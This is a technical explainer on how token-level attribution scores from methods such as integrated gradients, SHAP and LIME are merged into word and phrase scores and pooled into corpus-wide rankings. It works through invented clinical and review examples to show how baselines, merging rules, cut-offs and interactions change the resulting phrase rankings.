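# Combining token-level explanation scores into phrases and corpus-wide rankings, and what such rankings can show

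## What does a token-level explanation score measure?

A text classifier takes a document and returns a probability for each of several labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". Most classifiers now in use are neural networks with millions of numerical parameters or more, and nobody can read the reasons for a prediction from those parameters. So researchers have built explanation methods that give each piece of the input text, or token, a score for its part in one prediction. Analysts often combine these tokens into words and phrases, pool the scores over thousands of documents and publish the top of the resulting ranking. They present it sometimes as a description of the model and sometimes as a finding about medicine, law or social life. What such a ranking can show depends first on what the original scores measure.

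### From a clinical note to a row of scores

An imaginary classifier estimates the probability of surgery from the note "suspected appendicitis no fever". A tokeniser, a small program with a fixed vocabulary, first cuts the note into tokens, the units of text that the model takes as input. The vocabulary holds the most frequent words and word fragments in some large body of text, so common words tend to stay whole and rarer ones tend to be split. BERT, a widely used language model, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries drawn from general English, and it splits "appendicitis" into "app", "end", "ici" and "tis", as *Pre-training technique to localize medical BERT and enhance biomedical BERT* (2020) reports. SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, splits it into "append", "icit" and "is".

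These pieces may mean nothing to a doctor. The drug names atenolol and timolol share the ending "olol", but BERT splits atenolol into "ate", "no", "lo", "l" and timolol into "t", "imo", "lo", "l", so no single token matches the shared ending. *Infusing clinical knowledge into tokenisers for language models* (2024) tries to fix this problem.

So the four-word note becomes seven tokens. The model turns each token into a list of several hundred numbers, its embedding, runs the embeddings through its layers and outputs, say, 0.85 for surgery. An explanation method then gives each token an attribution score for how much, according to that method, the token pushed this one prediction up or down. The result might look like this, with invented numbers.

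| Token | suspected | app | end | ici | tis | no | fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.25 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The scores add up to 0.75. If the same classifier outputs 0.10 for a blank input, they account exactly for the rise from 0.10 to 0.85. Only some methods guarantee that the scores add up to this difference.

### Four ways to compute the scores

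**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of information, and move in a straight line to the real input x. At each point on the way they compute the gradient, the rate at which the output F changes when one input number moves slightly. The score of input number i is the average gradient times the distance covered:

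$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In text, the input numbers are the coordinates of the embeddings, so a token's score is the sum of the scores of its coordinates. Integrated gradients uses gradients along a path because the gradient at x alone can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though moving the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives this input a score of 1. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps usually replaces the integral.

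**Shapley values and SHAP.** The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, drew several earlier uses of it in machine learning together under the name SHAP. The tokens are the players and the model output is the payoff. For a set N of d tokens, with v(S) for the output when only the tokens in S are present, the score of token i is

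$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The score for token i is the average change in the output when token i is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the tokens one at a time. Seven tokens have 128 subsets, and each further token doubles the number. Exact calculation is generally infeasible above 20 features, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), so the software estimates the scores by sampling. The calculation also requires a definition of "absent" for a word in a sentence. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes two options, deleting the token or replacing it with another, and the scores mean something different with each.

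**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many damaged copies of the document by switching off random subsets of its words, and record the model's output for each copy. They then fit a simple linear formula g to those outputs by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here z is a damaged copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros marking which words remain in it, and π is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. The fitted coefficients are the scores, and a cap on their number keeps the explanation short. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same note can give different scores. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists this among LIME's known weaknesses. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's usual weighting does not yield Shapley values, and its scores can fail to add up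 to the output.

**Anchors.** A later method by the same three researchers, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, looks for a rule in place of weights. A set of words A is an anchor for a document x if the prediction almost always stays the same when A stays and the other words change at random:

$$\Pr\big[f(z) = f(x) \mid A \text{ present in } z\big] \ge \tau, \quad \tau = 0.95$$

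In "This movie is not bad", the pair "not" and "bad" is an anchor for a positive prediction. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) applies the anchor test to single tokens, which gives each token a probability between 0 and 1. This probability has no sign and is not a share of the model's output. It can also be high for a word that doesn't affect the model's prediction, if the rest of the document keeps the label the same when individual words change.

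Layer-wise relevance propagation, an alternative also used in text analysis, passes the output backwards through the network layer by layer, using a rule that keeps the total constant.

### Completeness and the choice of baseline

Completeness is the property that the scores add up to the model's output minus its output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, up to the error in approximating the integral. SHAP does too, with the model's average output over reference texts replacing f(x′). Under completeness, the scores are shares of the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, so they depend on the baseline, though they are easy to misread as shares of the prediction itself.

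Sarpong and Commey work through the smallest case, a model that multiplies two inputs. If the inputs record whether a note contains "chest" and "pain", the output is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. For a note with both words and a baseline with neither, the two inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each input equals the current value of the other, so each word scores ∫α dα = 1/2. If the baseline already contains "chest", only "pain" changes along the path, so "chest" scores 0 and "pain" scores 1. The model and note are the same in both calculations, and both sets of scores sum to 1, but the scores differ because each set compares the note with a different baseline.

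In the second result, "chest" scores 0 even though deleting it would drop the output from 1 to 0, so a score of 0 does not mean that the model ignores the word. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem extends to methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone. For such methods, a positive score does not in general imply that more of the feature would raise the output, nor does a zero score imply that changing the feature would leave the output unchanged. Without further assumptions, a user cannot count on doing better than random guessing at such questions. These are worst-case results over all sufficiently flexible models, and the paper's experiments used tables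 and images. They therefore rule out a general guarantee that the scores answer these questions reliably, but do not show that the scores for a particular text classifier are misleading.

Methods can also give different scores when the baseline is the same. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, call the choice between the two "somewhat subjective".

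For images a black picture is a natural blank. Text has no obvious equivalent, and the literature has not settled on one. Sundararajan and colleagues use embeddings filled with zeros, on the ground that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) prefers the mask token, the placeholder that BERT-style models learn to fill in during training, because it has had to stand for every word and should lie equally close to all of them. The same paper warns against the padding token, which fills up short inputs and could by accident resemble some real word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) offers some support: at a length of 100 tokens the model's output was 0.07 for a mask baseline and 1.12 for padding. (At a length of one token the figures were 1.36 and 1.40, so neither was neutral there.)

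In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four baselines on a model that rates how goal-directed a text is. They measured how much the output changed when they deleted the top-scored words or kept only those words. The mask token was the worst baseline, by a small but statistically significant margin, and they chose to use zeros.

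The right baseline seems to depend mostly on the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defends a mask baseline for a model whose training inputs constantly included masked tokens, and points out that models trained only to predict the next token never learn any input that means "nothing here". Even with a fixed baseline, integrated gradients can be computed in several ways. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) gets eight versions by combining two baselines, two step counts and the choice between explaining the probability or the raw score behind it.

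### One prediction, or the whole model

All of these scores belong to a local explanation, which is the set of attribution scores for a single prediction on a single document. A global ranking is a list of words or phrases ordered by their scores pooled over many documents. Scores from one document may not carry over to another. In "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader who applied that weight to "not good" would get the model's behaviour backwards. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) point out in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* that a method computes the scores in one document without reference to any other. An analyst who pools the scores therefore assumes that +0.20 in a four-word note is equivalent to +0.20 in a four-page discharge summary.

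An explanation's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model uses, and its plausibility is how sensible it looks to a person. A surgeon would find "appendicitis" at the top of the list plausible even if the classifier were really responding to the layout of the note. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only plausibility, and that faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree than as a yes or no. Researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness because nobody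 can observe the model's reasoning directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions of these tests can vary across tasks and models.

### What a ranking might be a claim about

Suppose "transferred from clinic" heads a global ranking for the surgery classifier. An analyst could mean three different things by publishing it.

- A model claim is about what the model uses: "The classifier raises its probability of surgery when a note contains 'transferred from clinic'."
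- A corpus claim is about what goes together in these documents: "In this hospital's notes, 'transferred from clinic' is more common among patients who had surgery."
- A domain claim is about how the world works: "A transfer from a clinic makes surgery more likely."

An example from Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME paper shows that a corpus claim can be true when the corresponding domain claim is false. Their classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on documents it had not seen. LIME listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers, among the reasons for a prediction. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those were labeled atheism. The corpus claim, that the word goes with the label, is therefore true, and a simple count establishes it without any model. The model claim, that the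 classifier relies on the word, is probably true as well. The domain claim, that atheists have some special attachment to the word, is obviously false. A false domain claim about a phrase from a medical record may be much harder to recognize, since a phrase and a label can go together in many ways without one causing the other.

The corpus claim can also be true when the model claim is false. If "appendectomy" and "appendix" nearly always occur together, a model may use one and ignore the other. The ignored word's SHAP score then depends on how the software is set to fill in absent words. The score is zero if the software fills them in independently of the remaining words. If it instead fills them in based on what usually accompanies the remaining words, the ignored word gets a nonzero score because its presence makes the other word likely. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020)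 describes the first setting as true to the model and the second as true to the data, and argues that the choice should depend on the analyst's purpose. Analysts who keep the default setting are also making this choice, even if they don't realize it.

The route from notes to a published claim has four steps:

1. **Score.** Run one explanation method, with a stated baseline, on every document to get a number for each token.
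2. **Merge.** Join neighbouring tokens into words or phrases with one score each. Aghababaei and colleagues add up the scores of a word's pieces, which would give "appendicitis" 0.70 in the note above.
3. **Pool.** Apply an aggregation function, the formula that turns a word's scores in many documents into one number, and sort.
4. **Interpret.** Decide whether the top of the list is to stand as a model, corpus or domain claim, and look for the evidence which that kind of claim needs.

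## How are neighbouring tokens merged into words and phrases?

Merging uses the token scores already computed, so it needs no further runs of the model. It first combines tokens into words, then words into phrases. The arithmetic is simple at both stages, but there are several reasonable ways to do it, and they can rank different phrases highest.

### From pieces to words

BERT's tokeniser puts "##" in front of any piece that continues a word. Suppose it splits "extubated" (taken off a breathing tube) into "ex", "##tub" and "##ated", and these pieces have scores of 0.10, 0.25 and −0.05. Analysts use three rules to combine the pieces' scores into one score for the word.

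| Rule | Calculation | Score of "extubated" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.10 + 0.25 − 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.30 / 3 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | largest of the three | 0.25 |

Only the sum preserves completeness. If the remaining tokens in the note add up to 0.45, the total for all tokens is 0.75. Replacing the three pieces with one word scored 0.30 leaves that total unchanged. Using the mean lowers the total to 0.55, and using the maximum lowers it to 0.70, so the scores no longer add up to the full difference from the baseline output.

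All three rules appear in published work. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025), which compares two detectors of biased news sentences, sums the scores of a word's pieces, with the stated aim of keeping scores additive. *TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023) and *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) also use the sum. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) takes the mean. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum, as does the stable-keyword method in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021). Software can hide the choice. *Inseq* (2023), a toolkit for explaining text generators, has ready-made components that merge pieces such as "Expl" and "anation" into one word, and then merge words into sentences.

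The rules differ most for words that the tokeniser splits into many pieces. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (Belew, 2025), a study of court decisions, found "habeas" split into three pieces and "circumstantial" into five ("ci", "##rc", "##ums", "##tan", "##tial"). If each of the five pieces scores 0.05, "circumstantial" gets 0.25 under the sum and 0.05 under the other two rules. The sum therefore tends to raise the scores of rare and technical words. That isn't necessarily an error, since the five pieces may together have contributed 0.25.

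The mean has the opposite problem, because it can hide a high score on a single piece. If "##tan" scores 0.25 and the other four pieces score zero, the word gets only 0.05. This could matter because *DePass* (2025) reports that a high score on one piece can mark the piece that triggers the model's memory of the whole word. The maximum would keep the 0.25, but it ignores pieces with negative scores, and a word with more pieces is more likely to get a high score by chance.

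The choice of pooling method sometimes makes little difference. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) pooled token scores over whole examples in a prompt and found the same overall trend with the sum as with the maximum. This offers only limited reassurance about phrase rankings, because an overall trend is a coarser result than the order of individual phrases.

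Gradient methods score each coordinate of a token's embedding, so these scores are combined into one per token before tokens are merged into words. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared two ways of doing this: the mean, which is the sum divided by a constant, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. They gave multilingual models sentences and their translations, and checked whether matching words got similar scores. For integrated gradients, the average correlation was 0.19 with the mean and 0.61 with the L2 norm. But the L2 norm is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of each token's effect, and it doesn't preserve completeness. The choice depends on whether consistency across translations matters more to the analyst than direction and completeness.

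### Joining high-scoring words

The simplest way to build phrases is to keep the high-scoring words and join those that touch. This threshold-and-join procedure has four steps:

1. **Mark.** Choose a cut-off τ and mark every word whose score is at least τ.
2. **Join.** Turn each unbroken run of marked words into one span.
3. **Bridge (optional).** If no more than g unmarked words separate two spans, combine the spans and include the words between them.
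4. **Score.** Give each span the sum, mean or maximum of its word scores.

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, built an early version for a type of network that reads a text word by word. Their word scores multiply, so a score of 1 means no effect, and they joined consecutive words with scores above 1.1. They used the result only as a list of candidates. For each candidate phrase they then went back to every place where it occurred, multiplied the scores of its words, and compared the average product for one class with the average for the other:

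$$S_1(w_1,\dots,w_k) = \frac{\text{average of } \prod_{l=1}^{k} \beta_{1,l}}{\text{average of } \prod_{l=1}^{k} \beta_{2,l}}$$

Here β₁ and β₂ are a word's contributions to class 1 and class 2, and the averages cover all occurrences of the phrase. This second step corrects for phrases that crossed the cut-off in one unusual document.

The top phrases for restaurant reviews included "hidden gem" and "worst customer service ever". A simple program that searched each review for the listed phrases, in order of rank, classified 86.5% of the reviews correctly, compared with 95.3% for the network. The phrases thus carried much of the information, but some were misleading in context. For example, the movie-review list included "is a great" as a positive phrase, which led the program to misclassify a review that complained about Hollywood wasting a great subject.

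The cut-off has no natural value. Zaman and Belinkov used 0.167 because it gave the best match with words that people had highlighted. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* also tunes its cut-off to reproduce word-level labels. Such tuning brings the selected words closer to what a person would choose, which improves plausibility but gives no evidence of faithfulness.

A cut-off can also come from each document's scores. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, tried several such rules on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Before joining any tokens, they selected those that scored above the average and above both neighbours. With integrated gradients, this selected 7.3 tokens per sentence pair when the average covered all scores, and 3.5 when it covered only positive ones.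 Human annotators had marked about four words.

### Why the length of a phrase affects its rank

If the words in "short-term memory impairment" score 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30, and the cut-off is 0.15, all three pass and form one span with a sum of 0.90 and a mean of 0.30. The full phrase ranks above "memory" alone, which scores 0.40, when spans are scored by their sum, but below it when they are scored by their mean.

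Neither result depends on these particular numbers. Adding a word with a positive score always raises a sum, so a ranking by sums favours long spans even when the extra words contribute little. A mean can never exceed the highest score in the span, so within one document the best single word always ranks at least as high as any phrase containing it. Dividing the sum by the square root of the length is a compromise (0.52 for the phrase, 0.40 for "memory"), but the analyst would have to justify the square root.

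The cut-off can also split one phrase into different versions when the same words occur in many notes. If "impairment" scores 0.14 in the next note, just below the cut-off, the span becomes "short-term memory". Both versions then appear as separate entries in a corpus-wide list, each with only part of the count, even though the doctors wrote the same three words.

### Bridging a gap

Many phrases contain a word with a score near zero. In "loss of memory", with scores 0.30, 0.02 and 0.40, a cut-off of 0.15 removes "of" and leaves two separate words. Allowing a gap of one word restores the phrase, but its score depends on whether the calculation includes "of".

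| Settings | Result |
|---|---|
| No gap allowed | "memory" 0.40, "loss" 0.30 |
| One-word gap, sum | "loss of memory" 0.72 |
| One-word gap, mean of all three words | "loss of memory" 0.24 |
| One-word gap, mean of marked words only | "loss of memory" 0.35 |
| "Of" removed before joining, mean | "loss memory" 0.35 |

Researchers have allowed for gaps between important tokens in different ways. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) compares a search for contiguous spans with one that can pair tokens a short distance apart. *An Augmentation Strategy for Visually Rich Documents* (2022), which looks for the labels next to fields on forms, joins all the tokens on a line if any of them is important. This is meant to recover words that the scores missed. It probably works well on forms, where a line may hold little more than a label such as "Total due", but line breaks in running text don't mark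 phrase boundaries.

Bridging can also change what a phrase appears to mean. Suppose a note contains "fever no cough" with scores 0.30, −0.20 and 0.25. Without bridging, the list shows "fever" and "cough", and a reader would reasonably assume the patient had a cough. Bridging a one-word gap gives "fever no cough", which is accurate but combines two separate findings, the presence of fever and the absence of a cough.

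### Scoring every short sequence

Another approach scores every sequence of one, two or three words, called an n-gram, without using a cut-off. A document of L words contains 3L − 3 n-grams, or 597 for a 200-word note. An analyst can give each n-gram the mean of its word scores, as a German study of care assessments does. The units are then the same in every document, so "short-term memory impairment" is counted wherever it occurs, whatever its words score there.

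The cost is a great deal of overlap. The three words of "short-term memory impairment" produce six entries:

| Sequence | Mean score |
|---|---|
| memory | 0.40 |
| memory impairment | 0.35 |
| impairment | 0.30 |
| short-term memory | 0.30 |
| short-term memory impairment | 0.30 |
| short-term | 0.20 |

A single high-scoring word can push several sequences above a genuine phrase. Any word away from the edges of a document belongs to six sequences of up to three words: itself, two pairs and three triples. If it scores 0.90 and its neighbours score zero, the pairs average 0.45 and the triples 0.30. All six would outrank a genuine three-word phrase whose words score 0.25 each.

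So a list of twenty phrases may contain far fewer than twenty findings. Deleting every entry that overlaps with a higher one would bring back the length bias. Within one document and with positive scores, it would leave mostly single words under the mean and mostly three-word sequences under the sum. Grouping overlapping entries under one heading, with the variants listed, loses less information. Entries can also express the same thing in different words. For example, Murdoch and Szlam's list for positive reviews has both "definitely come back again" and "will definitely be coming back", which no simple overlap rule would match.

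### What disappears when words or signs are dropped

Analysts often remove stop words, very common words such as "of" and "the", so that they do not fill the list. Standard stop-word lists can also remove negations. The English list in NLTK, a widely used language toolkit, includes "no" and "not". Applying it turns "not worth the money", one of Murdoch and Szlam's top phrases for negative reviews, into "worth money". Belew used the same list to separate everyday words from legal terms, which is safer because it sorts single tokens and does not build phrases from what remains.

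If the analyst removes words or punctuation before joining tokens, words that were separate in the text become neighbours. For example, "Denies pain. Chest clear" could produce the phrase "pain chest". The analyst can avoid this by removing stop words only from the edges of finished spans, as long as negations are kept.

*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* leaves out punctuation so that the word scores stay closer to the meaning of the text. But Kamp and colleagues found that punctuation made up roughly 10% of the four top-scored tokens for integrated gradients and two related methods, though not for the other methods they tested. They suspect that these three methods find the important region of a sentence but don't always pick the exact word. If so, a high score on a full stop reflects the importance of the words beside it, and leaving out the full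 stop discards evidence about those words.

Negative scores raise a similar difficulty. In the previous section's note, "suspected appendicitis no fever", the word "no" scored −0.05 and "fever" scored +0.05. Their sum is zero, which suggests that the phrase "no fever" had no effect. If an analyst discards negative scores, only "fever" remains, at +0.05, which suggests that fever raised the predicted probability of surgery for a patient who had no fever. Summing absolute values gives "no fever" a score of 0.10 but doesn't show whether the phrase raised or lowered that probability.

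Researchers also have to state when they take absolute values, because the order can change a word's score. Havaldar and colleagues add up the scores of a word's pieces and then take the absolute value, which would give "extubated" 0.30. Taking absolute values before adding would give 0.40.

### Using grammar, sentences or a person's judgement

All of these difficulties come from using the scores to set phrase boundaries. The alternative is to fix the boundaries beforehand. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) considers two tests for whether neighbouring words belong together: whether they share the lowest-level unit in a grammatical analysis of the sentence, and how strongly word-pair statistics associate them. The statistics gave sensible groups only after grammatical filtering.

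*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) describes MExGen, a method that uses a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. MExGen cuts off branches shorter than a maximum length, then rejoins noun phrases and attaches stray single words to their neighbours. It uses this maximum length instead of a cut-off on scores.

Kamp and colleagues asked whether explanation methods agree more on parsed phrases than on tokens. They treated a phrase as selected if at least one of its tokens was. Average agreement between pairs of methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases, on a scale where 0.5 is complete disagreement. But methods are more likely to agree by chance on larger units. When they shuffled each method's scores at random, agreement with the original scores averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. Most of the improvement seems to come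 from having fewer and larger units, although a simpler baseline in the same paper, with a fixed number of random selections, makes the gain look bigger.

The same study gives a reason to doubt any pooling of scores within a phrase. In a selected set of about 2,000 article–noun phrases, one method picked the noun 99% of the time, and in almost half of those cases another method picked the article. If each method systematically favours certain words within a phrase, adding or averaging the scores mixes that bias with the model's behaviour. Kamp and colleagues avoided the problem by recording only whether a method had selected the phrase.

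Sentences are even larger units, and much easier to identify. Token scores can again be summed or averaged. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages them, which keeps long sentences from scoring higher just because they are long. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues compared token scores with sentence scores in more depth in *More Than Words* (2021). They computed sentence scores both by adding up token scores and by having SHAP remove whole sentences. Their twelve test cases combined four language models with three sets of texts: film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles.

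The first test compared two versions of each model, trained from different random starting points, on the top-scored quarter of the units in each text. When SHAP removed whole sentences, the two versions agreed more on sentences than on tokens in eight of the twelve cases. For BERT on film reviews, the two versions had identical top sentences in 53% of reviews but never had identical top tokens. On the Wikipedia articles, however, agreement was higher for tokens with all four models.

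A second test compared explanations of a trained model with those of an untrained one, which should overlap little if the explanation method is good. Overlap was lower for sentences than for tokens in ten of the twelve cases. For BERT on film reviews, 49% of the reviews had no overlap at the sentence level, compared with 8% at the token level. Part of this difference again arises because a review has far fewer sentences than tokens. In a review of eight sentences, two random choices of two sentences have none in common 54% of the time, whereas two random choices of fifty tokens from two hundred almost always share some. With integrated gradients, sentences did worse than tokens on this test.

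Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and text. When SHAP removed whole sentences, the top sentences were more stable across runs than the top tokens in all twelve cases. When they added up token scores instead, sentences were often less stable than tokens. Merging token scores afterwards therefore did not reliably give the stability gained by scoring each sentence as a unit.

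They also asked people to classify texts with no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences. People classified film reviews most accurately without highlights, at 87%, compared with 80% with words and 84% with sentences. When they judged whether a Wikipedia article was promotional, a harder task, the figures were 62%, 61% and 65%. The paper concludes that sentences are significantly easier for people to use, but the difference in accuracy between words and sentences did not pass its corrected significance threshold on either task.

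*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the groups of words themselves, and SHAP then removes each group as a whole. In the paper's example, a model decides whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who dislikes raw meat. Scoring whole sentences identified the right two. When the user then split off phrases such as "signature and only dish", the score for how well the explanation predicted the effect of deleting or adding words rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

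Ten people, six of them with machine-learning experience, used the tool to make explanations. Four experts then each chose the most helpful explanation in ten sets of three. Each set had one explanation made by a participant, one by MExGen and one by PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP that groups words automatically. The experts preferred the participants' explanations 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. The sample is small, as Boyle and colleagues acknowledge, and a preference for human groupings is mainly evidence of plausibility. Users might also keep regrouping the words until the explanation confirms what they expected.

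Sentences rarely recur word for word, so there is little to pool for a corpus-wide ranking, and grouping words by hand is impractical for ten thousand notes. Parsed phrases look like the best compromise because they follow grammar and still recur across documents, though parsers may make mistakes on the clipped style of clinical notes.

### Settings that a paper must report

Two analysts with the same model, documents and token scores can publish different phrases. To make the list reproducible, a paper has to report the following along with the explanation method and baseline:

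- **Words:** the tokeniser, the rule for combining embedding coordinates, the rule for combining pieces (sum, mean or maximum), and the treatment of hyphens, capitals and punctuation.
- **Scale and sign:** any normalisation within a document, and whether negative scores stay, become zero or become absolute values, and at which step.
- **Cut-off:** its value or formula, whether it is the same for all documents, and what data the analyst used to choose it.
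- **Joining:** the largest gap allowed, whether the bridged words count towards the score, and whether a phrase may cross the end of a sentence.
- **Units:** the minimum and maximum phrase length, or the parser and its version if grammar sets the boundaries.
- **Phrase score:** sum, mean or maximum, with any correction for length.
- **Cleaning:** the full stop-word list, whether it contains negations, and whether removal comes before or after joining.
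- **Duplicates:** the rule for overlapping phrases and spelling variants, and how many entries it removed.

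## When does a phrase matter more than its separate words suggest?

All the merging rules above start from scores for single tokens. If a model added up the effects of its input words, the sum of those scores would describe a phrase completely. But the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it, as "not bad" and "not good" showed earlier. The interaction between words is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for.

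### "Not good" in numbers

Suppose a review classifier gives the following outputs, where positive numbers stand for praise.

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "good" | +0.6 |
| "not good" | −0.5 |

If the two words' separate effects were only added together, the output would be +0.4. With both words present, it is −0.5, so the interaction is −0.5 − (−0.2) − 0.6 = −0.9.

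The Shapley value averages each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and −0.3 if it comes after "not", which averages to +0.15. "Not" adds −0.2 if it comes first and −1.1 if it comes after "good", which averages to −0.65. Each word therefore gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction.

The two scores add up to −0.5, so an analyst who sums them gets the right total for the pair. But the scores don't show the interaction, because a purely additive model, with −0.65 for "not" and +0.15 for "good", would produce the same two scores. Deleting "not" would change the additive model's output to +0.15 and the original model's to +0.6.

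A rule that keeps only positive scores is worse, as it was with "no fever" in the previous section, because it drops "not" and lists "good" as positive evidence with a score of +0.15.

### Adding a third word

Adding "very" to the example requires four more outputs. The imaginary model gives 0 for "very" alone, −0.2 for "not very", +0.8 for "very good", and −0.9 for "not very good", which it treats as strongly negative. The single words contribute +0.4 in total. The pairs contribute −0.9 for "not" with "good", +0.2 for "very" with "good", and nothing for "not" with "very". Together these sum to −0.3, so the remaining −0.6 of the full phrase's −0.9 is a three-way interaction, which appears only when all three words are present.

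Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the words involved. "Not" gets −0.85, "very" −0.10 and "good" +0.05, so the summed score of "very good" is −0.05. An analyst could instead treat "very good" as one player, present or absent as a whole. With only two players, "very good" scores +0.05.

The sign has changed because the two calculations divide the three-way interaction differently. The summed words receive 2/3 of it, or −0.4. The merged player splits it equally with "not" and receives −0.3. In general, if m of an interaction's k words belong to the phrase, the sum receives m/k of the interaction and the merged player receives 1/(k − m + 1). These shares are equal for interactions between two words, so the difference comes only from interactions among three or more.

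There are at least two other reasonable scores for the same phrase:

| Calculation | Score of "very good" |
|---|---|
| The phrase alone, compared with an empty text | +0.80 |
| The phrase added to "not" | −0.70 |
| The phrase as one player (the average of the two above) | +0.05 |
| The sum of its words' Shapley values | −0.05 |

None of these is a mistake. They answer different questions, and much of the disagreement between phrase-scoring methods comes from this.

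### Owen values and nested groups

Treating a phrase as one player gives no scores for the words inside it. Owen values, another idea from game theory, give both. They average over only those orders in which the members of a group enter one directly after another. For word i in a group of b words, with m groups in total,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{H}\sum_{T}\frac{|H|!\,(m-|H|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(b-|T|-1)!}{b!}\,\big[v(H\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(H\cup T)\big]$$

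Here H runs over all collections of other whole groups, and T over all sets of other words in the same group.

If "very good" is a group and "not" stands alone, four of the six possible orders remain. "Very" then scores −0.05 and "good" +0.10, which sum to the merged player's +0.05. If "not very" is the group instead, "good" scores −0.05. The grouping therefore determines whether "good" counts as positive or negative evidence in this sentence. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) reports a similar dependence for images, where common ways of dividing a picture into regions violate consistency properties that the groups should have.

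Grouping also changes how much credit interchangeable words receive. *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Fulop, 2024) gives an example with three features, two of which can substitute for each other. Shapley values give these two 1/6 each and the third 2/3. Putting the two substitutes in one group raises their credit to 1/4 each and lowers the third feature's to 1/2.

PartitionExplainer, the SHAP software's default method for text, applies this idea to groups within groups:

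1. **Build a tree.** Join adjacent tokens into small groups and those into larger ones, until one group covers the whole text.
2. **Score the whole.** Run the model on the full text and on a fully masked text. The difference is the score of the top group.
3. **Split.** Run the model with only the left half present, then with only the right half. Each half's score is the average of what it adds when it enters first and when it enters second.
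4. **Repeat.** Split each half in the same way, both with the rest of the text present and with it masked, down to single tokens or until the budget of model runs is used up.

A group's score never depends on the model's output for fragments of the group, such as "speech" without "delay". According to SHAP's documentation, the computation needed for exact scores grows with the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced, rather than exponentially. For a model with no interactions, the results equal ordinary Shapley values.

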